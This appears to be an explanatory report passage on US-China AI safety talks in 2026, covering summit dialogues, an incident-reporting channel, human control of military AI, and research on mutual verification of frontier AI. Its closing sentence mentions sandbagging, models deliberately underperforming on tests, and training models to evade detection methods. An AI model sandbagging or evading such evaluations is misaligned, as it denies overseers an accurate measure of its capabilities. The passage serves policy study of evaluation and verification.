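The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but none of the announcements described here mentions joint tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls AI safety talks one of the most important results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but notes that only China had announced them as a formal outcome. In September the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and benefits, with a round planned for November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue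 amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work.

Researchers from the United States and China have started to study how verification between the two countries could work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses checks based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It concludes that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

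The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy research institute, suggests that the two countries share their approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens. Nuclear specialists could likewise compare how many attempts they allow, how they count refusals and how they grade unclear answers, without revealing their test questions. Methods for catching sandbagging would be harder to share, because a developer that knew them could train its model to evade them.
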